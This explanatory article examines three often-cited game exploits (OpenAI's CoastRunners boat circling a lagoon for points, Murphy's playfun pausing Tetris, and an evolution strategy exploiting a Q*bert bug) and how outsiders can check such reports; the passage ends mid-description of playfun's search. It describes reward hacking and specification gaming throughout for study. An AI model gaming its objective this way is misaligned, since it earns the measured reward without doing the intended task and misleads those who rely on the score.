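# Three game-playing exploits and the evidence for them: CoastRunners, paused Tetris and Q*bert

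## How a program can exploit a game's score, and how others can check the report

A game-playing program exploits a game when it scores well on the measure its designers chose without doing what they or the game's makers intended. Three such exploits are often cited in writing about AI. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a reinforcement learning agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. In *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, Murphy (2013) presented playfun, a search program for Nintendo games that paused Tetris just before losing and left it paused. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) reported that an evolution strategy had found a bug in the Atari 2600 game Q\*bert that gave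 it close to a million points.

The stories are easy to retell but harder to check. How much an outsider can verify depends on how the program worked and what its makers released.

### Why a score is only a proxy

OpenAI wanted to measure how well learning systems race. CoastRunners awards points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing. For human players it probably does, more or less, because they pass the targets as they race. But nothing keeps a program on the route if all it does is accumulate points. Clark and Amodei concluded more generally that people often cannot specify exactly what they want a system to do, so they use "imperfect but easily measured proxies".

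Researchers still had decent reasons to rely on scores. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced a platform that turns Atari 2600 games into learning problems by identifying the accumulated score and whether the game has ended, so nobody has to define good play separately for each of dozens of games. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues count it as an advantage that an independent party wrote the games, which keeps out the experimenters' bias. They also warn that a high score is not necessarily a sign of progress in AI, because in some games an agent can maximize it by getting stuck in a loop of small rewards and ignoring what a human would consider the point of the game. The games' independence helps explain this problem, since their designers set the points for human players and had no reason to consider how a program that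 only maximized points would play.

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". People also call it reward hacking when the objective is a reward signal. In one example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm learned to flip the block upside down instead.

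Krakovna and colleagues use "specification" broadly, to include the training environment as well as the reward, so their definition also covers exploits of simulator bugs. It can therefore apply both to the boat, where the scoring worked as its designers built it, and to the Q\*bert bug. The definition also depends on what somebody intended. They write that a loophole is a good sign if the aim is only to find out whether an algorithm can reach a given objective, and the Freiburg group listed its program's discovery of bugs among its paper's contributions. Krakovna and colleagues place welcome and unwelcome surprises on a single spectrum and say they have no objective way to tell them apart. Whether a run counts as an exploit therefore depends partly on the designers' purposes, so a recording of the run isn't enough to decide it.

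### Three ways of arriving at a high score

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy so as to collect more of it. The policy is the rule, these days usually a neural network, that turns what the program observes into its next action. Many RL algorithms work by estimating how much reward will follow if the program takes action *a* in state *s* and then carries on with its policy:

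q(s, a) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

Here E means the expected value, the Rs are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that usually makes later rewards count for less. Only rewards count toward the sum, so crossing a finish line does not in itself raise it if crossing adds nothing to any R. If crossing also stops the program from earning more points, it lowers the sum.

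An evolution strategy (ES) also ends with a policy, but it gets there without putting a value on single moves. The version that Chrabaszcz and colleagues used starts from a list of network parameters θ and makes many variants of it, each by adding its own random noise ε. Every variant plays one whole episode. The algorithm then sorts the variants by score, keeps the best μ of them and moves θ toward their weighted average:

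θ(new) = θ + σ(w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w_με_μ)

The step size σ sets how large the random changes are, and the weights w give the top scorers more influence. In Freiburg each round had 798 variants, and for most of the analysis the best 50 contributed to the average. Only the total score for the episode counts, so a policy that sacrifices a life can still do well if its total goes up. One of the two Q\*bert exploits relies on sacrificing a life in this way.

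Playfun searches for moves instead of training a policy. A companion program identifies which values in the console's memory tend to rise during a short recording of a person playing, and Playfun treats further rises as progress. To choose its moves, Playfun saves the complete state of the game, tries a sequence of button presses, checks the memory, then restores the saved state and tries another sequence. It then plays the ten frames of input with the best prospects and repeats the process from there.

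These methods produce different outputs for others to examine. RL and evolution strategies produce network weights, which anyone who has them can run on a new game from a new starting position. Playfun produces a list of button presses that fits one course of events. If the situation changes slightly, the list may be useless, although the search can be run again.

### Emulators, save states and input recordings

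The Nintendo and Atari experiments both ran on emulators, programs that imitate a game console closely enough to run its original games. Murphy describes the essentials for the Nintendo Entertainment System: an array of 2,048 bytes for the memory, a simulation of the processor working through the game's code, and a keyboard or joystick connected to the eight bits that stand for the controller's eight buttons. Murphy used an emulator called FCEUX. The Arcade Learning Environment uses one called Stella. Both setups can write a save state, a complete snapshot of the emulated machine from which play can resume exactly. (CoastRunners is the odd one out here, a web game that OpenAI used with Universe, its own software for training agents.)

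Emulation of this kind is deterministic, meaning the same starting state and inputs always give the same result. A recording of the inputs is therefore enough to reproduce an entire run. The Nintendo reads its controller at most once per video frame, about 60 times a second, and eight buttons fit in one byte, so an hour of play comes to roughly 216,000 bytes. Anyone with the game and the right emulator can replay the recording and watch the run.

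A recording stays synchronized with the game only if the playback matches the timing of the emulator on which the player made it, according to NESdev, a reference site for Nintendo programmers. TASVideos, a site that publishes game runs made with the help of emulator tools, requires that a save state loaded ten times lead to exactly the same continuation each time, and that the host computer's clock have no influence. Physical consoles add another difficulty because, as Murphy notes, a real Nintendo's memory holds undefined values until a program writes to it, whereas emulators tend to fill it with a fixed pattern.

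Determinism also makes some scores less impressive than they look. Machado and colleagues tested an algorithm they call the Brute, which keeps a tree of everything it has tried and follows the best path found so far. In the Atari game Asterix it averaged 6,909 points. When they added "sticky actions", a 25 percent chance at each step that the emulator repeats the previous action instead of the new one, the average fell to 308. DQN, a standard RL method, lost only about a tenth of its score. An older and milder precaution is the no-op start, a random number of idle steps at the beginning of a game. The game is deterministic after those steps, and Machado and colleagues point out that an agent can still trigger bugs with a perfectly timed sequence of actions. They give Q\*bert as an example.

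### Five kinds of check

ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, defines an artifact as a digital object that authors made for a study or that the study generated. For exploits, the term can reasonably include anything released with a result that others can examine, such as a video, code, trained weights or an input recording. The game should also count, because hardly any further checking is possible without the same version of it.

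In an invented example, a research group posts a two-minute video of a game in which a gardener is supposed to cross a field. The gardener stands beside one bush and picks a berry each time one grows back, and the score climbs to 40,000. The group writes that its program has learned to farm berries.

An outsider can first inspect what the group released. A video, if genuine, shows that such a run happened, but not whether the program plays this way every time or did so once in 200 attempts. It also doesn't show what the program was rewarded for. The reward may have been points, or a bonus for every second it stayed alive, in which case the berries are incidental. Papers sometimes give these details. Chrabaszcz and colleagues published a video of the Q\*bert bug and also reported that the same network, started from slightly different conditions, got a low score in 22 of 30 runs. An outsider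 can check the reward in the code, if the released version is the one used to make the video.

If the group has also released an input recording, the outsider can replay it, given the game, a compatible emulator and the correct starting state. A replay is much stronger evidence than footage because video frames are easy to tamper with, which is why TASVideos wants recordings to store the player's inputs. A successful replay proves that the game awards 40,000 points for those button presses. It doesn't show who or what chose them, because a patient human could have written the same file, and it covers only one run.

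Rerunning the work means running the released code again. This can take little computing time if the trained weights are available. For example, a reader can start the network from a hundred different positions and count how often the gardener stays by the bush. Repeating the training or the search takes longer. Each Freiburg training run used 400 processors for ten hours, and playfun needed about an hour on a high-end desktop to produce 16 seconds of play. The result may also differ, since Chrabaszcz and colleagues found that training runs with identical settings but different initial values often ended with very different scores. One failed rerun is therefore weak evidence against the original report. Even a successful rerun will repeat any mistakes in the original code.

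Here, reproducing the behaviour means obtaining it independently, with newly written software, with another algorithm, or by hand on a real console. This requires the least from the original authors, since a good description and a copy of the game may be enough. It shows that the berry bush gives points whichever program is playing, but not that the first program found it in the way the group described. The terms are known to cause confusion. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the computing society's definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" to match other fields. Under the current definitions, a result is "reproduced" when an independent group gets it using the original authors' artifacts, which corresponds to a successful rerun here. "Replicated" is closer to what this section calls reproduction, because it requires the second group to develop its artifacts completely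 independently.

Last, someone can try to explain why the game awards the points and why the program settled on this way of playing. The first may take a study of the game's code and memory. The second requires the reward and the training records, and ideally an experiment in which regrown berries earn nothing and the program is trained again, to see whether the gardener leaves the bush. An explanation can sometimes come before the other checks, since the game's rules may state openly that regrown berries earn points. A result can also come with video and code but no explanation. Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that the Q\*bert bug occurred "for a reason unknown to us".

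### The public lists of examples

Most people probably learn about these cases from lists. The best known is a spreadsheet that Victoria Krakovna, first author on the 2020 article, started in April 2018 with 30 examples. By the time of the article, she and her colleagues had expanded it to around 60, using earlier lists and contributions from other researchers. A third-party copy from April 2024, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62, so the list had barely grown in four years. Anyone can submit new examples through a public form, and the live version may have changed since.

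Each entry has eight fields: a title, a description, a link to a video or image, the authors, the original source, a link to that source, a credit for whoever supplied the example, and a link for the credit. Many of the credits go to older collections, including one by Gwern Branwen and a 2018 paper on digital evolution by Lehman and colleagues. The CoastRunners exploit is listed as "Boat race" and the Tetris one as "Tetris pass", while Q\*bert has two entries, one for each exploit. Most descriptions are one or two sentences long.

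The video field is blank in more than half of the entries in the 2024 copy, including the one for Tetris, although Murphy put videos of playfun on a project website. The copy has no fields for code, trained weights, input recordings, the reward, the number of runs or whether anyone else has reproduced the result, so readers have to look for these in the original source.

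## CoastRunners: the boat that circled for points

CoastRunners is a Flash game by Longanimals that people could play on the games site Kongregate. Most players understand the aim as finishing a boat race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for its reinforcement learning systems, and on 21 December 2016 Clark and Amodei described what happened when one of those systems trained on it.

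### What the agent did

The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets and steered the boat in a large circle, knocking them over again just as they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. Even so, OpenAI reported that the agent scored 20 percent more than human players on average, and more than a player can score by completing the course normally.

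The boat's timing is better evidence of learning than the more memorable fires. A boat stuck in a corner might hit the same few targets by accident, but one that keeps arriving as they reappear has probably had its route shaped by the points. The game can't have deducted many points for the fires and collisions if the boat's total still came out ahead, and perhaps the boat lost only time.

Nearly nine years later, Clark (2025) told the story slightly differently in a conference speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. In the speech, the boat heads for the centre of the course, drives through one high-score barrel, turns hard, bounces into some walls and sets itself on fire on its way back to the same barrel. In the 2016 account, the boat turns in a wide circle, hits three targets and collides with other boats. Both descriptions could fit different moments of the same run. Where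 they conflict, the 2016 account deserves more weight because it was written soon after the experiment, and anyone can count the targets in the video.

Clark also says that Amodei found the behaviour and reacted by saying "I love this boat", because it explained the safety problem.

### How circling can outscore racing

Clark and Amodei don't give the value of a target, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the full course has 50 targets worth 100 points each. A boat that completes the course and hits each target once scores 5,000. A boat that circles in the lagoon hits three targets per circle and scores 300, so after 20 circles it has 6,000 points, 20 percent more.

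Whether the boat has time to score on 20 circles depends partly on the respawn time, the delay before a target reappears. Suppose the race takes 100 seconds and the drive to the lagoon takes no time. If the boat completes a circle every five seconds and the targets are always back in time, it scores 60 points a second, compared with the racer's 50. If the targets take ten seconds to return, the boat can score on only ten circles, for a total of 3,000 points, however fast it drives.

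More generally, let *n* be the number of targets on the course, *k* the number in the lagoon, *c* the seconds per circle (never less than the respawn time) and *H* the length of the episode in seconds, meaning the stretch of play from the start to the reset. If all targets are worth the same and the episode is long enough to finish the race, circling wins roughly when

k × H / c > n

With three targets in the lagoon, 50 on the course and 100 seconds to play, a circle has to take less than six seconds.

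The formula also shows why the length of the episode matters so much. Suppose that crossing the finish line ends the episode, but a boat that never crosses it can play on for 200 seconds. With a ten-second respawn time, the circling boat earns only 30 points a second, well below the racer's 50. It still finishes with 6,000 points, because the racer stopped earning at 5,000. Circling can therefore be a slower way of collecting points and win anyway. (If the race has several laps and the targets come back for each one, the racer's total goes up too.)

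The agent may also discount later rewards. The table below adds discounting to the same invented race. It assumes the points are spread evenly over time, and the discounted totals are rounded.

| Respawn time | Maximum episode | Discount per second | Value of racing | Value of circling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 100 seconds | none | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| 10 seconds | 100 seconds | none | 5,000 | 3,000 |
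| 10 seconds | 200 seconds | none | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| 10 seconds | 200 seconds | 0.1 percent | 4,760 | 5,440 |
| 10 seconds | 200 seconds | 1 percent | 3,170 | 2,600 |

In the last row, racing is worth more because the extra points from circling arrive too late to count for much. At that discount rate, the slow circle would never catch up, because 30 points a second forever is worth only about 3,000 points.

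A heavy discount can also have the opposite effect and favour staying in the lagoon. If the lagoon's targets will return in five seconds and the next targets on the course are 20 seconds away, a discount of 10 percent a second makes a point in the lagoon count for 0.59 and a point on the course ahead count for 0.12. The stretch ahead would need to hold almost five times as many points to make leaving worthwhile. The same game can therefore favour either behaviour, depending on the settings the experimenters choose.

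OpenAI establishes that targets earn points, that the game doesn't directly reward progress and that targets reappear. The only other description seems to be *Coast Runners*, an undated blurb on the games portal JoriGames. It describes a speedboat game with nine circuits in which the goal is to reach the finish line first, but it doesn't mention points, targets or respawning. It doesn't name a developer either, so it may describe a different game with nearly the same name. If it is the same game, we still don't know which circuit OpenAI used. Finding the point values, the respawn time, any time limit and the effect of crossing the line would require playing the game or taking its file apart.

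### Two claims about the score

The 20 percent in OpenAI's post is the agent's margin over human players, whereas in the invented example it was the margin over a perfect race. The post gives no figure for its comparison with normal completion. One claim can be true without the other. Suppose people average 5,000 points and the agent averages 6,000. Both claims hold if the best possible race scores 5,800, but if it scores 7,000, the agent still beats people by 20 percent without beating the best normal race.

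To check the comparison with people, an outsider would need scores from a sample of players and from a fair number of the agent's episodes, all on the same circuit and under the same time limit. It would also help to know how much practice the players had and what OpenAI told them to do. The instructions matter because people trying to win a race will ignore out-of-the-way targets, such as those in the lagoon, that they might well discover if they were trying to score points.

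The playing conditions can matter even more than the instructions. When OpenAI announced *Universe*, its training software, in 2016, it reported that an agent had learned to score +17 in Pong, on a scale from −21 to 21. Humans scored only −11 because this version of the game ran at four times normal speed. There is no sign that OpenAI sped up CoastRunners, but a human average is of little use without knowing the playing conditions.

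Testing the claim about normal completion requires the highest score a normal race can earn, not the average. Someone would have to add up the points for every target a boat can hit during a race, plus any bonus for finishing. They would also have to decide what counts as normal, such as whether a racer who doubles back once for a missed target still qualifies. Having expert players run a few races would be easier, but it couldn't prove the claim. It could only refute it, if a clean race beat the agent's score.

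Of the two claims, the one about normal completion matters more for what the story is supposed to illustrate. If a clean race could have scored more than circling in the lagoon, the agent explored poorly, and a better learning algorithm might have fixed that. Early in training, an agent presses keys more or less at random, so it is much more likely to hit three targets close together than to steer a lap well. It could then settle in the lagoon and never discover the higher-scoring race. The reward function is clearly at fault, as Clark and Amodei argue, only if circling beats every normal race, because a better algorithm would then find the lagoon more reliably.

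OpenAI is probably right that circling can score more than finishing the race. If each target gives points only once in a normal race, the score has a fixed maximum, and a boat that keeps hitting respawning targets will eventually exceed it unless the time limit is strict or the targets respawn slowly. This argument makes the claim plausible, but the only evidence for the actual game is OpenAI's statement.

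### What Clark and Amodei left out

The post is a short piece for a general audience, and nobody would expect a full methods section in it. The trouble is that no companion paper seems to supply one. Clark and Amodei don't report:

- the learning algorithm, the network or the discount factor
- how many times they trained an agent, and how many of those agents ended up in the lagoon
- how long training took
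- which circuit they used and what ended an episode
- how many people played, how experienced they were and what they were trying to do
- the scores themselves, for the agent or the people, or how much they varied

The number of training runs is probably the most serious gap after the scores. If nine out of ten agents went to the lagoon, the game's scoring more or less determines the behaviour. If only one in ten did, its behaviour in the video may have much to do with luck, and there would need to be an explanation for why the other nine didn't go there.

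OpenAI's Universe announcement, published 16 days before the boat post, explains how OpenAI trained agents on Flash games. An agent in Universe sees the pixels of a remote desktop and sends back keyboard and mouse events, with no access to the game's internals. For Atari games, OpenAI could read signs of success directly from memory, but Flash games store this information in too many different ways. Many show a score on the screen, so OpenAI built a neural network to read the digits and used the result as the reward. It reported that RL worked on "several racing Flash games" after some standard adjustments, such as rescaling the rewards. The credits list Amodei under both the initial agent results and the RL baselines. CoastRunners may well have been one of those racing games, but the announcement doesn't name it.

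If the boat's agent did train this way, a misread digit could have given it points that the game never awarded. Nothing suggests that this happened, and a large error would show up as a mismatch with the score on the screen. Still, a full account of the reward would have to cover the digit reader as well as the game.

The set-up may also help to explain why OpenAI relied on the score in the first place. The obvious alternative is to pay the boat for progress around the course, but for that the software has to know where the boat is. Universe treated every program as a picture with a keyboard attached, which is what allowed it to take in a thousand Flash games at once. When OpenAI asked developers to contribute, it described good candidates as having an on-screen number that it could parse as a reward, or else well-defined objectives. For a game like CoastRunners the score was the number closest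 to hand. (In their article for DeepMind (2020), Krakovna and colleagues describe the points as a "shaping reward" given to the agent, although Clark and Amodei mention no reward beyond the game's own score.)

### The remedies OpenAI proposed

Besides more care in designing rewards, Clark and Amodei suggested three lines of research. They didn't report trying any of them on the boat.

The first was learning from demonstrations, in which the agent copies how people play and needs no explicit reward. Nearly everyone who plays CoastRunners tries to finish the race, so an agent that only imitated them would too, and it would have no incentive to circle in the lagoon. But in its Universe announcement, OpenAI had described using demonstrations to give agents a sensible starting point, then using RL to optimize the given reward. In CoastRunners, that second stage would still have optimized the flawed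 score. Starting from a decent racing style might have kept the agent out of the lagoon, or might only have delayed its arrival.

Another option was human feedback, where people judge the quality of whole episodes or share control with the agent while it plays. Clark and Amodei thought it possible that "a very small amount of evaluative feedback" would have been enough to stop the circling. That seems reasonable here, since anyone who watches the boat for half a minute can see that it isn't racing. It's less clear whether so little feedback would be enough in tasks where the exploit is harder to spot.

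Clark and Amodei's most ambitious idea was transfer learning, which here meant training on many similar games and inferring a "common sense" reward for the new one. Since most racing games are about finishing, the inferred reward might favour finishing too, regardless of how CoastRunners awards points. This is closer to how a person approaches an unfamiliar game. Clark and Amodei acknowledged that it could fail. An agent trained on games in which leaving the road carries little penalty might also leave the road in a setting where doing so is disastrous. And if a neural network infers the reward, it may be vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs that cause a network to make large mistakes. The learned reward could then be high in situations that correspond to no sensible goal, and an agent that found one would collect reward without doing the intended task, much as the boat did in the lagoon.

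### The video and the game

The main thing OpenAI released with the story was a screen recording of the boat. DeepMind's article includes a clip credited to the same post, so viewers don't have to rely on the player embedded in OpenAI's page. A viewer can time the circles and, where the on-screen score is legible, estimate the points per second. These measurements would replace some of the invented numbers above, but not the human average or the maximum for a normal race, which the footage doesn't show.

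The game is in a worse position because it ran on Flash, and Adobe stopped supporting Flash Player at the end of 2020. In *FlashRL* (2018), Andersen, Goodwin and Granmo of the University of Agder in Norway noted that several browsers had already dropped Flash and warned that good environments for RL could disappear with it. Platforms such as Universe ran Flash games inside a browser, an approach they considered no longer viable.

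Their alternative, also called FlashRL, runs the game in a separate Flash player such as Gnash instead of a browser. It draws the picture to a virtual screen in memory, and the learning program reads that screen and sends keystrokes through a remote-desktop connection. The first version came with several thousand games collected from around the web, some untested or unlabelled. Andersen and colleagues don't mention CoastRunners, but someone with a copy of the game's file could use their method to let an agent play it, provided the Flash player handles that file correctly.

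Since then, volunteers have built other ways to keep Flash games playable, including Ruffle, an open-source emulator of Adobe's player, and Flashpoint, a large archive of web games. Either might let people play CoastRunners today, but there appears to be no published test confirming that the game runs properly in them, with its targets reappearing at the original rate. An emulator that runs the game a little too fast or too slow could change whether the targets are back when the boat comes round.

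The JoriGames page may point to a playable version. Before using that version as evidence, someone would need to confirm that it is the Longanimals game and that nobody changed the scoring when adapting it for modern browsers.

### Universe and its successor

It isn't clear whether outsiders could load CoastRunners through Universe, which OpenAI released to the public, even while Flash still worked. The first release had 1,000 Flash games, only 100 of them with reward functions. OpenAI used a different racing game, Dusk Drive, in its sample code. It distributed the Flash games with their rightsholders' consent and thanked a long list of partners, which includes Kongregate but not Longanimals. That list may be incomplete, so it doesn't rule CoastRunners out. OpenAI's internal use of the game doesn't show that it was in the public package either. This could be checked in the list of environment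 names in the Universe source code.

If the game wasn't on that list, outsiders had no easy way to add it. Andersen and colleagues complained that OpenAI did not let individual developers add environments to Universe and offered little documentation on how to contribute. OpenAI had intended to change this, and promised at launch to release its integration tools "in upcoming weeks".

According to the README for OpenAI's *Universe*, each environment had two parts. The client ran alongside the agent, sending its actions and collecting its rewards. The remote ran the game, usually in a Docker container, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. OpenAI published the client's source code but provided the remotes only as finished containers. It said it would release their source code later, along with the tools for adding games. That promise is still in the README, below a notice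 that OpenAI has abandoned Universe in favour of another library, Retro.

An old copy of the Flash container could now be quite valuable. According to OpenAI, the container ran the games in a Flash-enabled version of Chrome and didn't rely on the user's own browser, so an old copy may still work. If it includes CoastRunners, it would also have OpenAI's start-up routine for the game and possibly the score reader.

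OpenAI's *Gym Retro* (2018) announced more than 1,000 games for consoles such as the Sega Genesis and the Nintendo Entertainment System, which ran on emulators. It did not take over the Flash games. Its design was better in several respects for checking an exploit. The release included the tool for adding new games, which Universe users had been waiting for, and it could save a run as an input recording for others to replay. The repository's owner archived it on 29 May 2026, so the code is now read-only.

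A recording from Universe would have been harder to replay. OpenAI could save the remote-desktop traffic between agent and game, so it may once have had a recording of the boat. But Universe games ran in real time, and the lag between an action and its effect varied, so resending the same keystrokes would not guarantee that each one reached the game at the same moment as before. The boat had to arrive as three targets reappeared, so a small delay could make it miss one and throw off its timing from then on.

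OpenAI doesn't seem to have released the boat agent's code or trained weights either. It did publish a starter agent for Universe, which it describes as an implementation of A3C, an algorithm in which several copies of an agent play in parallel and pool what they learn. OpenAI doesn't say in the README or the boat post that the boat used this program, and an outsider who trained the starter agent on CoastRunners would be running a new experiment.

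### Attempts to get the same behaviour again

No independent reproduction of the behaviour in the original game appears to have been published. The closest supporting evidence comes from OpenAI itself, which, while working on Gym Retro, found "numerous examples" of agents that farmed points instead of completing a game's mission. It showed clips from Cheese Cat-Astrophe and Blades of Vengeance in which the characters loop endlessly because doing so earns points quickly. These are different games on different software, so the boat's behaviour was evidently not just a quirk of one Flash game or of Universe's digit reader. The clips make it easier to believe that an agent would settle in the lagoon, but they are not evidence that it outscored human players by 20 percent.

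A partial check would not need machine learning. Someone with a working copy of CoastRunners could drive a careful race, hit as many targets as possible and record the score. They could then circle in the lagoon for as long as the game allows and compare the scores. An hour of this might settle how long the targets take to return, whether the game has a time limit and whether finishing earns a bonus. It could also provide much stronger evidence for the claim about normal completion, especially if circling scored far higher. A lower score from circling would be weaker evidence against the claim, because the agent may have steered more precisely than the human player.

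Showing that a program learns to circle without being told to takes more work. Andersen and colleagues tested their FlashRL platform on Multitask 2, a game in which the player juggles several mini-games at once. They trained an agent for two days using a variant of DQN, and its progress stalled at around 400 games. They suspected that more training would have helped, but the platform could run a game only at its normal speed, usually 30 frames a second. At that pace, 10,000 races of 100 seconds each would take more than eleven days on one copy of the game. Running many copies in parallel would cut the time, and OpenAI routinely ran dozens of Universe environments at once.

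The new experimenters would also have to guess at everything missing from Clark and Amodei's account, including the discount factor and when an episode ends. If their agent went to the lagoon under a range of reasonable settings, that would be good evidence that the game's scoring leads agents there. If it raced to the finish instead, it would be hard to tell whether the original account was wrong, or in what way, because the result might depend on their guesses. In the invented race, changing the discount from 0.1 to 1 percent a second can be enough to make a circling boat race instead.

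## Playfun: how Murphy's program learned what counts as progress

Murphy's 22-page paper on playfun lists ten arbitrary constants for the main search alone, calling each one "a scarlet letter of personal shame", whereas OpenAI's post about the boat leaves out nearly every setting needed to repeat the experiment. The paper came out on 1 April 2013 at SIGBOVIK, a spoof conference at Carnegie Mellon University. The Association for Computational Heresy's *A Record of the Proceedings of SIGBOVIK 2013* (2013) puts it in a track called "Time Travel, Space Travel, and Other Fun Games for Children", and Murphy added a note saying that the work is "100% real".

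Playfun's companion program, learnfun, derives the measure of progress from a minute or so of human play. The main novelty was that nobody tells either program the rules of the game or what its score means. A README from April 2013, preserved by glennimoss in *marionet*, lists another program, tasbot, which also searched for solutions but needed someone to write the objective by hand.

### Reading progress from memory

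Each of the console's 2,048 bytes of memory holds a number from 0 to 255. With so little space, games tend to keep important information at fixed addresses. In Super Mario Bros., one byte holds the number of lives, another the current world and another the level within that world. Learnfun reads only these bytes, frame by frame, and ignores the picture and sound.

The program also needs some idea of what winning looks like in a list of numbers. To keep things simple, Murphy assumes in his paper that winning always consists of some value going up, then immediately gives a case where this is too naive. Yirka (2013), in *Programmer creates lexicographic ordering code to play early Nintendo games*, presented this assumption as a discovery that numbers in memory grew when the player was doing well.

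In Mario, world 2, level 1 comes after world 1, level 4, so the level number drops from 4 to 1 even though the player has advanced. Learnfun handles this with a lexicographic ordering, which works like alphabetical order. Two words are ordered by their first letters, and by their second letters only if the first letters match. Similarly, learnfun can compare two moments in Mario by world, and by level only if the worlds are equal. Since 2 is greater than 1, the pair (2, 1) ranks above (1, 4) despite its lower level number.

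The general definition covers any ordered list of memory locations L₁, L₂, …, Lₖ. Memory A ranks below memory B if A has the smaller number at the first listed location where they differ. If they match at every listed location, they tie, even if other bytes differ.

The same method handles large numbers. One byte can't count past 255, so a game might store a score in two bytes, the first of which counts the 256s. When the score goes from 255 to 256, the bytes change from (0, 255) to (1, 0). The second byte falls to 0, but the pair as a whole goes up. The locations on a list can also be unrelated. Learnfun can put the world first, the number of lives second and part of the score third, if that order fits the recording.

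### How learnfun builds an ordering

Learnfun builds each list one memory location at a time. The value at a new location must never fall between two neighbouring snapshots that are tied on the list so far, and it must rise between at least one such pair. If several locations qualify, learnfun picks one at random, and it stops when none do.

An invented recording with five snapshots and four bytes shows how this works.

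| Snapshot | World | Level | Position | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 90 | 11 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 20 | 12 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 50 | 13 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 14 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60 | 15 |

At the start, every snapshot ties with the next, so a location qualifies only if it never falls. The level and the position both fall, so only the world and the clock qualify. Suppose learnfun picks the world. Snapshots 3 and 4 are no longer tied, so the level's fall between them no longer matters, and the level now qualifies. Once learnfun has added the level, the position qualifies too, because the only remaining ties are 2 with 3 and 4 with 5, and the position rises both times. The result is ⟨world, level, position⟩, which is close to how a person would describe progress in the game.

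But learnfun might have picked the clock first. The clock rises at every step, so it would break all the ties and end the list. By learnfun's rules, ⟨clock⟩ is as good an ordering as ⟨world, level, position⟩, even though it only measures how long the game has been running.

Something similar happened with real data. From a recording of 4,000 frames of Super Mario Bros., a little over a minute of play, Murphy printed one ordering that never decreases. It uses 43 memory locations, and he didn't think it was a great objective. Its value stays the same for long stretches. Most of the smooth rises happen during transitions between levels, when the game ignores the controller, and he suspected they came from timers.

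### Slices and weights

Requiring an ordering to hold for a whole recording rules out a lot of useful information. Mario sometimes has to step back to get around an obstacle, and one step back disqualifies his position on the screen unless something earlier on the list changes at the same moment. Learnfun therefore skips everything before the first button press and builds many orderings from different slices of the rest.

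Fifty orderings come from the whole recording. Another three come from each tenth of it, to pick up goals that apply only for a while, as in a swimming level. The rest come from snapshots across its full length, taken every 100, 250 or 1,000 frames from several starting points. A sample taken every 100 frames rarely includes a half-second step backward. Murphy thought, from the look of the graphs, that the snapshot orderings made the best objectives, although they were noisy from moment to moment.

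The sparsest slices also produce more orderings that fit by chance. A 4,000-frame recording sampled every 1,000 frames gives four snapshots, and four different numbers arranged at random will be in ascending order about one time in 24. So learnfun has to distinguish orderings that describe the game from those that merely fit their slice.

It does this by checking each ordering against the whole recording. Learnfun lists all the distinct values that the ordering takes, from lowest to highest, and notes how far up the list each frame stands. Murphy calls this the value fraction. With ten distinct values, a frame at the lowest has a value fraction of 0, the next 0.1, and so on up to 0.9. The weight of an ordering is its value fraction on the last frame minus its value fraction on the first:

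weight = VF(last) − VF(first)

An ordering that starts at 0.1 and ends at 0.9 gets a weight of 0.8, the end value minus the start value. If the difference is negative, learnfun sets the weight to zero, and the ordering has no further influence.

Murphy first defined the weight as the sum of the changes in value fraction from one frame to the next. The intermediate values cancel out in this sum, so an ordering that climbs steadily gets the same weight as one that jumps around wildly between the same two endpoints. He noted that this could be improved. The clock scores very well by this measure. It also matches Murphy's description of the ideal objective, which has its lowest value on the first frame and its highest on the last, and increases steadily in between.

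### A bug in the weights

While writing up the formula for the paper, Murphy noticed that the program didn't follow it. The code began its sum one step too early, with a nonexistent frame whose value fraction it set to zero. The first real frame therefore counted as a rise from zero, however high its value fraction already was. The middle terms of the sum cancel, so the faulty weight was just the value fraction on the last frame.

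| Ordering | First frame | Last frame | Correct weight | Weight with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises through the recording | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Starts high and hardly rises | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Falls through the recording | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

Because of the bug, learnfun treated the first two orderings as the same and gave some weight to the third, which Murphy's method should have rejected. Playfun therefore searched for ways to raise a mixture of good and useless measures.

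### How playfun chooses its next move

Murphy developed Playfun's search through a series of failed attempts. He first had the program try all 256 combinations of the eight buttons on every frame and keep the one that raised the objectives most. At best, Mario twitched in place. One frame of input rarely changes anything by the next frame, and most of the combinations are ones no person would press.

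Murphy then cut the human recording into chunks of ten frames, a sixth of a second each, and called them motifs. There are about 10²⁴ ways to press the buttons over ten frames, but a 4,000-frame recording contains at most 400 motifs. Playfun draws common ones, such as holding right, more often than rare ones. Choosing the best motif at each step worked better than choosing inputs one frame at a time, but hardly better than playing motifs at random. To clear a tall pipe, Mario has to hold the jump button for 40 or 50 frames, so the benefit appears only after several motifs in a row.

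Danger posed a similar problem. When Mario is running at an enemy he can no longer avoid, his progress may still look good for a few more frames. Even his death hardly changes the memory until the game sends him back to a checkpoint. Playfun therefore has to judge a move by where it could lead some seconds later, much as a chess program does.

It keeps a stock of 40 futures for this purpose. A future is a candidate sequence of button presses between 50 and 800 frames long, or roughly one to 13 seconds, and playfun makes the first ones by stringing together random motifs. Each round of the search then goes as follows:

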